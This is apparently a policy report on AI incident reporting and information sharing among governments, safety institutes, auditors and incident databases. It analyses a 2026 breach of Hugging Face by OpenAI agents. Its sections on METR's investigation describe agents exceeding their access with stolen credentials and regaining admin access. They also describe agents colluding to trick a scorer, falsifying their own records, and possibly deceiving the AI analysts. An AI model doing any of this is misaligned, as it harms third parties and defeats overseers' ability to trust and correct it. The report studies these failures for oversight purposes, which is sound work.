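A voluntary scheme can cover more kinds of event than a legal duty, which lawmakers have to define precisely enough to punish companies that ignore it. In the states, this has produced a definition that excludes nearly every known incident of 2026. Suppose 100 control incidents happen in a year and a narrow legal duty covers the five worst. If companies report 90% of those, officials can expect 4.5 reports. A voluntary scheme covering all 100 would produce more reports if companies reported at least 5% of them.

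Under voluntary reporting, companies would choose which incidents to report. In a hypothetical case where they reported 20 mild incidents and withheld the five worst, officials would have more reports but know less about serious danger than if they had received only those five. Officials would also be unable to tell a company with few incidents from one that rarely reports them. A legal duty to report gives employees and investigators a rule to cite when a company finds a problem and doesn't disclose it.

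Another argument for a reporting duty is competition between companies. Kolt and colleagues observe that a developer may hesitate to report if it expects its rivals to keep quiet, because it alone would suffer the bad publicity. A law that applies to all developers removes most of that disadvantage. It also requires reports from the companies least willing to cooperate, which may include those with the weakest safety practices.

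Trump objects that more regulation would hinder the United States in its competition with China, NDTV reported. This objection is stronger against a law that delays releases than against one that requires a short notice after an incident. From January 2027, developers covered by New York's law will need staff who can file reports within 72 hours, even without a federal law. A broad federal definition could still burden companies, which would have to investigate and classify many small events.

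Kolt and colleagues raise the more serious problem that a duty to disclose safety test results could discourage companies from testing rigorously. A company that runs fewer tests, or searches its old records less, has fewer failures to disclose. A reporting law would therefore work better if it also required a minimum amount of monitoring, but officials would then need either access to the company's systems or a trusted auditor to check compliance.

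The government's response to Anthropic shows how officials can discourage voluntary reporting by treating a report as an admission of guilt. Anthropic found the incidents in late September, told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October and contacted the Force the next day. That day, the Force's leaders publicly called the activity "fraudulent" and demanded remedies. They had reason to want faster notice, and the affected organisations were entitled to help. But another company could conclude that it is safer to stay silent about an incident nobody else has noticed.

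Federal cybersecurity law combines a duty to report incidents with legal protection for the reports. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require certain operators of essential services to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once CISA's implementing rule is in force. CISA can subpoena an operator that does not report. In return, a narrow safe harbour keeps only the report itself out of court. Congress could give AI developers similar protection.

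The remaining difficulty is deciding which events developers must report. A workable rule could require a short notice whenever a developer learns that its agent has acted on an outsider's system without permission. This would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches and Anthropic's visa applications. Developers could continue to report near misses and contained failures to CAISSI voluntarily.

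## Information passed between governments

A safety institute sometimes needs information that only another government has. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so those two governments are best placed to question them. A developer may also report an incident to only one authority. For example, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, while Californian officials considered it below their state's reporting threshold.

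AI-assisted cyberattacks also target government agencies, and each agency keeps the logs of its own systems. By early December 2026, separate attacks had targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If the attackers had all used the same model, or the same method of bypassing its safeguards, none of the three could have learned this from its own logs alone.

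### How governments exchange information

Governments rarely publish the full terms on which they share information about AI. This table shows what they can usually share by each route and who must agree.

| Route | What may pass | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum between two institutes | Research findings, test methods, staff and sometimes access to models | Both institutes, and normally the developer for anything it supplied in confidence |
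| Joint test | The model, the tasks and the results | Both institutes, and the developer if the model is closed |
| International network of institutes | Mostly methods, standards and finished research | Each institute, for what it contributes |
| Confidentiality agreement under the EU AI Act | Confidential information held by the Commission or a member state | The Commission or the member state, once it has an agreement with the other country |
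| Security and intelligence agencies | Details of attacks, software flaws and secret test results | The agency that supplied the information, including before the recipient passes it on |

The British and American institutes signed the most ambitious known memorandum in April 2024. According to AISI, they agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. They needed the developers' cooperation for their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 later that year, because both models were unreleased. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model that they could test without the developer's cooperation.

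Britain's memorandum with Australia, from May 2026, is more modest. According to the Australian Government, its three aims are to share information on AI capabilities, risks and testing practices, to do joint research, and to support the international network. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that it also provides for staff exchanges. None of the aims mentions incident reports. The memorandum could have sped up news of the Medicare breach only if OpenAI had told UK AISI about it first.

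The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a British minister told Parliament that the United Kingdom had coordinated the network since December 2025 and that its ten members included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, the United States and the EU. The remaining founding members were Britain, France, Japan and South Korea.

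A network saves its members a lot of negotiation, since ten institutes would need 45 memoranda to connect every pair. But an institute that shares something with the network must trust all nine others with it. The members have therefore worked mainly on how to test models. In July 2025 they published a joint exercise on testing AI agents for fraud, cyber risks and leaks of sensitive information, and a year later they met in Seoul to discuss best practice in evaluation. There is no public sign that they exchange developers' usage data or incident reports.

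The EU could share incident reports with other governments under Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires officials to keep companies' information confidential. Arnold and Llerena point out that its fifth paragraph allows the Commission and member states to share such information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. The paragraph does not require the developer's consent. However, it refers to the "regulatory authorities" of other countries, and neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. On a strict reading, the Commission would have to send the information to another British or American body, which might not be free to pass it to the institute. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena described such an exchange system as something governments still had to build.

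Security agencies can exchange more sensitive material. The agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intelligence for decades, and a recipient usually needs the supplier's permission to pass anything on. An institute with cleared staff could learn this way how an attacker had used a model, but it might not be allowed to publish the finding or even describe it to the developer.

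### What an institute can safely share

At the network's first meeting, its members promised to share research, evaluation results and technical tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, tried to work out what would be appropriate for those two institutes, which then had the best access to developers.

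In her method, an institute first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, consensus or other institutes' capacity. If it would, the institute then asks whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security, and whether the information contains a company's secrets. If both answers are clearly no, the institute should share the information. If either is clearly yes, it should keep the information out of the network for now. Anything less certain needs a case-by-case decision.

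| Class | Example | Other information in the class |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers", to share by default | A definition of an AI incident | Evaluation standards, testing software, lessons on how to run an institute |
| "Gray area", to decide case by case | Results of a pre-release test, shared after the model's release | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do |
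| "High trust", to keep out of the network | Results of the same test, shared before release | Access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

A test result can become safer to share once a new product is released, because competitors can then buy the product and test it themselves. Before release, they might learn from the result what the product can do. The institute's detailed methods can still be risky to share after release, because a criminal could use them to draw out dangerous abilities.

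Thurnherr warns that an institute could lose developers' trust if it shares their information too widely. A company with no legal duty to cooperate could then withhold information, and the institute might not know enough to ask for it. Work on common standards would also become harder. She notes that the relationship would matter less if institutes could compel disclosure. The EU AI Office has that power, so it depends less on developers' goodwill than UK AISI does.

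The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a document, independently of the others. If an institute sends the document to one ally, it adds a 2% risk of a leak. If it sends the document to all nine other members of the network, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 17% (1 − 0.98⁹). This is why Thurnherr suggests that an institute might still share high-trust information with one close ally.

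Her classes are broad, as she acknowledges, and an institute can often make a sensitive document safer to share by removing details. A full report of a break-in at a developer might show thieves how to steal a model. A notice that an agent had escaped through a badly configured internet connection could omit the company's name and network plans and still warn other institutes, at much less risk. If institutes kept all information about such incidents in the high-trust class, most of the network would learn about them from the press.

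Sharing can also lead institutes to use the same tests, so they may all miss the same danger. Thurnherr therefore wants several institutes to examine some results independently. This is a practical reason to give more than one country access to an important model. The events of autumn 2026 showed how much such access depends on the developer's home government.

### The dispute over British access in autumn 2026

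The American government had already used export controls in June to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew both models worldwide for several weeks. This account comes from Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays Financial Times reporting. The European Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had tested both models before their release.

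The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to a source quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. By August, two people familiar with the matter were saying that the government decided which organisations could use the strongest models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean.

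On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without first giving UK AISI access. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic announced that only American organisations had the model, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received it.

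The reason remains unconfirmed. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, according to the Financial Times. Anthropic declined to comment, but its announcement said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access.

On 24 September Politico reported, citing unnamed sources including a senior US official, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment and the White House did not reply (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).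 The British official's confirmation makes the report more credible, but neither company nor the White House has publicly confirmed the request.

The unnamed US official defended the request by saying that the White House wanted to review each model and secure American systems before sharing it with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. That fits the official's account only if American agencies had tested Astra first, which is possible because OpenAI had submitted it to the White House's own testing scheme.

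The United States has a reasonable case for reviewing a model before other governments do. A model that is very good at hacking might find flaws in software that American agencies use, and the agencies would want to repair those flaws before anyone else could look for them. But this order can easily leave other governments no time to test the model before release. Suppose a developer makes a model available to governments 30 days before release. If the American review takes 20 days, UK AISI has 10 days left. If it takes all 30, UK AISI gets the model on the same day as the public, when its advice can no longer affect the release.

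The United States could also lose useful information. Developers have credited UK AISI, but not the American center, with finding several vulnerabilities in recent models, and Arnold and Llerena describe UK AISI as a source of trusted expertise for American policymakers. If UK AISI tests a model late or not at all, the developer may release it with flaws the institute would have found.

In public, the British government played down the dispute. It said UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". De Zoete told MPs that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, he also said UK AISI had not been singled out, because Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside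 the United States had Mythos 5.1. Some officials were more worried in private. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, announced that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

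Narayan's announcement did not make clear what had changed, because the only model he named came from Google, which was not among the companies in Politico's report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the restriction may have lasted longer. UK AISI had already had no access to Mythos 5.1 since 1 September.

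Stronger evidence came on 1 December, when UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version of the model, which came out in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. The model broke through a simulated company network in 5 hours and 18 minutes. The institute had spent five months building the test and expected it to last much longer.

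Early access affected that result because the institute tested the model without the usual protections against cyberattacks, while OpenAI released the public version with stricter safeguards. The institute gave its findings to the prime minister before publishing them. The National Cyber Security Centre then warned British organisations that any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

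It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed full access. Inc. Russia reported that UK AISI's 30 November letter to the prime minister drew on data shared by both companies, but a company can share data about its research without giving access to its newest model. The institute published more work on Mythos 5 in October, but no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 had appeared by the end of that month.

When asked whether the restored access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will get early access. They recommend that it also do work that depends less on developers' goodwill, such as research on tracing an AI agent's actions to its operator. That research would also help governments compare their logs after an attack.

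### Blockages inside a country

Information can also be delayed or blocked before it leaves a country. In the Medicare case, the Australian government was slow to pass the information to its own institute, but in the United States the law can prevent sharing.

Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal use. They find this hard to understand because those assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, which is mainly the federal government's job. New York expressly allows such sharing. California allows incident reports to be sent to the federal government, but that permission does not mention summaries of these assessments, and SB 53 limits access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

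A developer might tell California in a summary that an unreleased model has begun to hide its mistakes from the company's engineers, though not in a way that qualifies as a reportable incident. If CAISI were testing an earlier version of the same model at the time, it would have good reason to look for the same behaviour. But it might never hear about the summary, and would not know to ask about it.

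The restriction does protect developers' secrets, because each additional agency that holds a summary is another place it could leak from. A company might also write less candidly if it expected its summary to circulate among federal agencies. A narrower rule could largely address both concerns by letting state officials send summaries only to named federal bodies that accept the same duty of confidentiality.

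An institute could also avoid the problem by asking the developer for a copy. These confidentiality rules bind the officials who receive a report, and do not usually stop a company from sharing its own information. CAISSI could use its voluntary agreements to request everything that a developer files with a state, and UK AISI could ask for copies of reports to the EU AI Office. This would be little extra work for the developer, which would already have written the documents. The developer could still refuse, but the institute would then at least know that a document existed.

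### The channel between the United States and China

China is the hardest case because it has many of the most capable developers outside the United States and is America's main rival. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel meant to carry news of AI incidents between the two countries, Axios reported. The channel is much narrower than the British and American institutes' agreement to share research and access to models.

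A channel between governments could be valuable in an emergency. If an AI agent running on Chinese servers broke into an American hospital, American officials might take it for a deliberate attack by the Chinese government. A quick message from Chinese officials that a company had lost control of the agent could prevent retaliation, if the American officials believed it. They would want evidence, such as the agent's logs, but those logs might also reveal how capable the model was. Each government would therefore have to decide how much to disclose about its companies' technology in order to be believed.

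## Evaluators, auditors and incident databases as intermediaries

A government that doubts a developer's or another government's account of an incident can rely on an outside intermediary that has examined the evidence. The intermediary may have skills that officials lack, and both sides may trust it. But the institute then learns only what the intermediary saw, chose to write down and was allowed to share.

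| Intermediary | Who usually pays | What it can see | Who usually hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluator | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | What the developer agrees to show | The developer |
| Statutory auditor | The audited company | The records that the law and the contract open to it | The company, and any authority the law names |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the agreement | Work inside the company, as far as the agreement allows | The developer |
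| Industry body | Its member companies | What members submit | Other members |
| Public incident database | Donors or governments | News reports and public submissions | Everyone at once |

The terms of the agreement can matter more than who pays. METR, for example, took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI could still remove material from METR's report.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

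OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse how its agents had behaved in the July 2026 breach, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood is an American nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three organisations agreed terms on 29 July, and two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood started work at OpenAI's offices that evening.

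According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators' visit to OpenAI was planned for two days, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the agents' main message board and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the team had stopped on 31 July as planned, it would have had less than a quarter of those transcripts, all chosen because they looked suspicious.

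The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the unreleased model that drove the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset.

They checked how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the records captured a little over 90% of that activity. An institute that receives only a finished report can't run this kind of check.

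### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received tasks impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together to get a passing score anyway.

OpenAI announced in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR found a different main motive. The agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Test designers could not have removed this motive by hiding the answers better.

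Agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain false entries that agents created as experiments. The ones METR found were small and obvious, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint report, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

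This evidence bears on whether California's law required OpenAI to report the breach, which depended partly on whether the agents had deceived their developer. The agents tried to hide what they had done, but mostly from a scoring program, and lawyers could dispute whether fooling a developer's scorer counts as deceiving the developer. METR published the evidence 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, long after California's 15-day reporting period would have ended.

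Three investigators could not have covered all the material in six days by themselves, as many transcripts run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. The copies made errors that the team missed for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that the change was malicious. METR warns that its account may therefore be too charitable to the agents, and it could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied.

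### What the agreement left out

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dates from 7 July or later. The investigators had seven questions to answer, about the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. An institute would need most of this information to judge whether a similar breach could happen again.

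METR had proposed a broader standard in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators under that standard would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation could supply basic facts sooner.

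The records also covered only the agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Transcripts from agents that faced impossible tasks but never looked for the board might have shown what kept those agents within their limits.

Evaluators can easily leave out such negative results because they seem uninteresting, but an institute needs them to interpret the positive ones. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An institute that sees one alarm but not the 19 tests that found nothing will take the alarm much too seriously.

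OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private version given to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators could state whether any redactions had removed something important without explanation, and they reported that none had. Readers have to rely on METR for this assurance, which is better than relying on OpenAI.

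METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It also acknowledged that these concerns affected its decisions during drafting and redaction, but stood by its conclusions.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy posted on the LessWrong forum, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States. METR was there by invitation and did not have the board's legal powers.

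Evidence was lost each time someone passed it on:

| Hand-over | What passed | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the investigators | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Records of agents that never used the board, and of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Private report to public report | Findings, methods, limitations and 30 raw passages | Most of the raw passages, some details of the main model's training and use, and the names of some outside services |
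| Public report to Forlini's news story | The main numbers and the agents' motive | The fact that AI agents did much of the analysis |

### How OpenAI's own account differs

OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day that METR and Redwood published their 91-page report. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

OpenAI's account covers a longer period, from early May to late July, and includes events that METR could not examine. For example, on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. That model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, but its later training differed. OpenAI says this episode played no part in the Hugging Face breach, but it shows that similar behaviour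 was not confined to the two models METR examined.

METR's report explains much more fully than OpenAI's why the agents acted as they did. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does quote some of the models' reasoning, including from agents that refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical.

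Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR's report partly fills this gap by explaining that the instructions allowed only one route to each answer and warned that an agent using another route would fail. Forlini found that Hugging Face's report was more technical than OpenAI's and included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

Some of OpenAI's most reassuring claims concern its safeguards, which METR and Redwood did not have permission to assess. OpenAI found that the set-up it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. It also believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both claims may be true, but they rest on experiments OpenAI ran after the event, when it knew what to look for.

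The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its key findings, and OpenAI describes it as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Under American law, this arrangement can let a company keep an expert's work confidential even during a lawsuit. An institute therefore can't assume that an outside expert's findings will ever be shared outside the company.

Together, the two reports give an institute reason to ask OpenAI whether the test overstated its models' hacking skills even before anyone noticed the message board. Before the breach, the models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. METR cites an estimate by the test's designers that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route. If that estimate applies to the same tasks, at least 269 were impossible by that route, so the models had found accepted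 answers to at least 70 of them in some other way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

### What reached governments

Reuters' sources said someone had notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed its agents' activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities and had been transparent about its findings, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The spokesperson did not name the authorities. The statement came about a week before METR began work, so those conversations could not have included METR's findings.

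Every institute could read the public report from 26 August. OpenAI received a private version with more than three times as many passages of raw reasoning. An institute with a voluntary agreement could ask the company for that version or for the transcripts.

Institutes also withhold information when they act as the intermediary. In July, UK AISI disclosed that a model it was investigating had tried to hack its test systems, but did not name the developer, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. Withholding the name may have protected the institute's access to the developer's models, but any other institute testing those models would have had good reason to want to know it.

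### Audits and evaluators inside companies

METR investigated by invitation after something had gone wrong, whereas an auditor would visit a company regularly and compare its conduct with a standard. Arnold and Llerena argue that auditors would also be well placed to gather facts after an incident, since governments will probably need some outside help to process the information they receive.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Its law does not name a safety institute as a recipient, so CAISSI would depend on the company or state officials for the full findings or a summary. In California, SB 813 concerns independent checks on AI developers, and AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. An institute could use a registry to identify auditors to ask, but would not get any findings from it. If an independent check ends in a certificate, the institute learns that the company passed,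 but not by what margin.

Under the White House Accord, companies plan to hire outside auditors themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Both arrangements are voluntary, so they give CAISSI no legal right to the findings. To get the full findings, an institute would need the developer to agree in advance that the auditor or evaluator may share them.

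METR's experience is a good argument for embedding evaluators. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit. On the third, they learned that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. A permanent evaluator would have more time to correct such mistakes and could notice problems before they became public. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board in late May, about two months before METR arrived. An embedded evaluator with access to the same information might have recognised the danger, but would have needed permission to raise the alarm outside the company.

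An evaluator who stays for months may also come to share the company's assumptions, and has more to lose from a dispute than one who visits for a week. The agreement could reduce these problems by letting the evaluator choose which records to examine and speak to an institute without the company's approval.

Auditors and evaluators can also make comparisons that no single company can. Suppose an auditor has five clients, and three of them fail to cut off internet access properly during tests. Each company knows only about its own failure, while the auditor can see the problem is common. If the auditor's contracts allowed it to tell an institute that three of five clients had failed, without naming them, the institute would learn about a weakness across the industry. But there are so few frontier developers that outsiders might be able to guess the names.

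An industry body can make similar comparisons. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Engineers at such a body's member companies can understand a technical warning and act on it quickly. But the members are also competitors and may not want to describe their failures to one another. The body answers to its members rather than to the public, so an institute may hear of a warning only if a member passes it on.

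The July breach shows why a channel for reporting agents' behaviour would be useful. On 6 July, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw in one of JFrog's products, a day after finding that agents had compromised the service that used it. The cybersecurity industry has long had customs for reporting flaws to the software's maker, so this warning reached a company that could act on it. But the leaders handling the incident did not yet know how significant the agents' cooperation was. Testing resumed the next day, and the warning about the agents did not reach anyone outside OpenAI who could act on it.

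### What public incident databases can record

Public incident databases do not need a developer's permission to collect reports. Wei and Heim describe the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database, which accept reports from anyone, filter them and publish the results. The OECD's AI Incident Monitor, launched in 2023, searches the web for news reports of AI incidents and classifies them.

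These collections cover many harms that the state laws on frontier AI exclude, such as fraud, fake sexual images and election disinformation. However, Wei and Heim found that the collections often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Companies and governments have also contributed little, and most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors came from civil society.

A database can be much better if the people who run the technology contribute to it. An American directory of dam incidents combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections, and has a system for immediate notifications. Even so, eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied also had reporting systems other than independent databases.

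News reports are a poor source for events inside companies. On 13 May 2026, during a training run, one of OpenAI's agents used a stranger's exposed credentials to search for a file on Hugging Face. On 26 May, other agents used exposed credentials to create a project there, an event that OpenAI found no evidence was connected to the July breach. OpenAI described both May events in its August report. A database that relied on the press could not have recorded either at the time, even though both involved another company's service. A near miss confined to the developer's own systems is even less likely to produce a news story.

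Early news reports can also be wrong or incomplete. A database entry based on OpenAI's first statement would have recorded that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, and its editors would have had to add METR's finding about the scorer in late August. Databases could also count the incident differently. The agents used accounts on four other services during the attack, so one database could list a single breach and another five events.

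### Incidents with open models

Developers cannot supply deployment and incident data when a model is open-weight and runs on someone else's machine. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues for independent reporting that also covers the companies and people who deploy such models. Their October memo responds to New York's new law, which applies to developers of models above a computing threshold. They want the criteria for coverage to include how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

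In June 2026, a team at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. The worm could change its strategy as it spread. A small model may fall well below the legal threshold and still do this kind of damage.

Matias and Zhang also warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. METR's evidence gives this some support. Agents falsified some of their records, but the examples METR found were crude. The memo also calls for common standards for incident reports and later analysis, cheaper ways to report, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

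The hardest problem for this proposal is finding someone who knows what happened and is willing to report it. A criminal who runs an open model will not file a report, and a small business may not realise that its agent has damaged another company's system. The victim and any security firm it hires are more promising sources, but they may not be able to tell which model was involved.

In the July breach, OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. This helped the companies establish that they were investigating the same event. If an attacker uses an open model, the matching records may exist only on the attacker's computer. An institute could download the model and test whether it could carry out such an attack, but that would not prove that the model had done so.

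## What an institute loses when others gather the data

An institute delegates when it lets another body gather or judge data that it would otherwise gather or judge itself. For example, an institute that accepts OpenAI's test of a new model instead of running its own gives up the raw results, and its staff lose practice in testing. Asking OpenAI for its usage logs is not delegation, because no institute could produce those logs.

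### Five forms of delegation

An institute can leave data gathering to the developer, a private auditor, a contractor, another agency or another country's institute. This table shows the usual arrangement for each, although a contract or statute can change most of the details.

| Who does the work | Who keeps the raw data | Who can ask follow-up questions | Who employs the skilled staff | What the institute needs to take the work back |
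|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | The institute, but the developer can refuse unless a law obliges it to answer | Developer | Its own testers and access to the model |
| Private auditor | Mostly the developer | The developer as client, and any authority that the law or contract names | Auditor | Its own testers and access to the model |
| Contractor that the institute pays | Whoever the contract names | The institute | Contractor | Copies of the data, test questions and software |
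| Another agency at home | That agency | The institute, if the agency cooperates | That agency | Usually a decision by ministers or the president |
| Another country's institute | The foreign institute and the developer | The foreign institute | The foreign institute | Its own testers and its own agreement with the developer |

A contractor is the easiest to control, because the institute pays for the work and can include a right to the data in the contract. An auditor costs the institute nothing, but the developer is the auditor's client.

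Raw data are most valuable for answering questions nobody thought of when the test was run. After agents misbehaved in one of its tests in July 2026, UK AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar conduct. If an outside firm had run those tests and supplied only the scores, the institute would have had to ask the firm to search, and the firm might already have deleted the transcripts.

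### How delegation could weaken an institute

The main argument against delegation is that it gradually weakens the institute. An institute that runs fewer tests attracts and keeps fewer skilled testers. Without them, it becomes worse at deciding what to ask developers for, so it relies more on the summaries that developers and auditors choose to write. It also has fewer people who could spot errors in those summaries. When nobody notices an error, the results seem fine, so the institute sees no reason to start testing again.

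If an institute with 20 testers loses a quarter of them each year and stops replacing them because an auditor now does their work, it will have about eight left after three years (20 × 0.75³). They can still attend meetings and read reports, so ministers may not notice the loss until they need the institute to investigate something on its own.

The evidence for each step varies a great deal:

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
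|---|---|---|
| Fewer tests lead to fewer skilled staff | Public bodies struggle to recruit testers, but for reasons that include pay | Conjecture |
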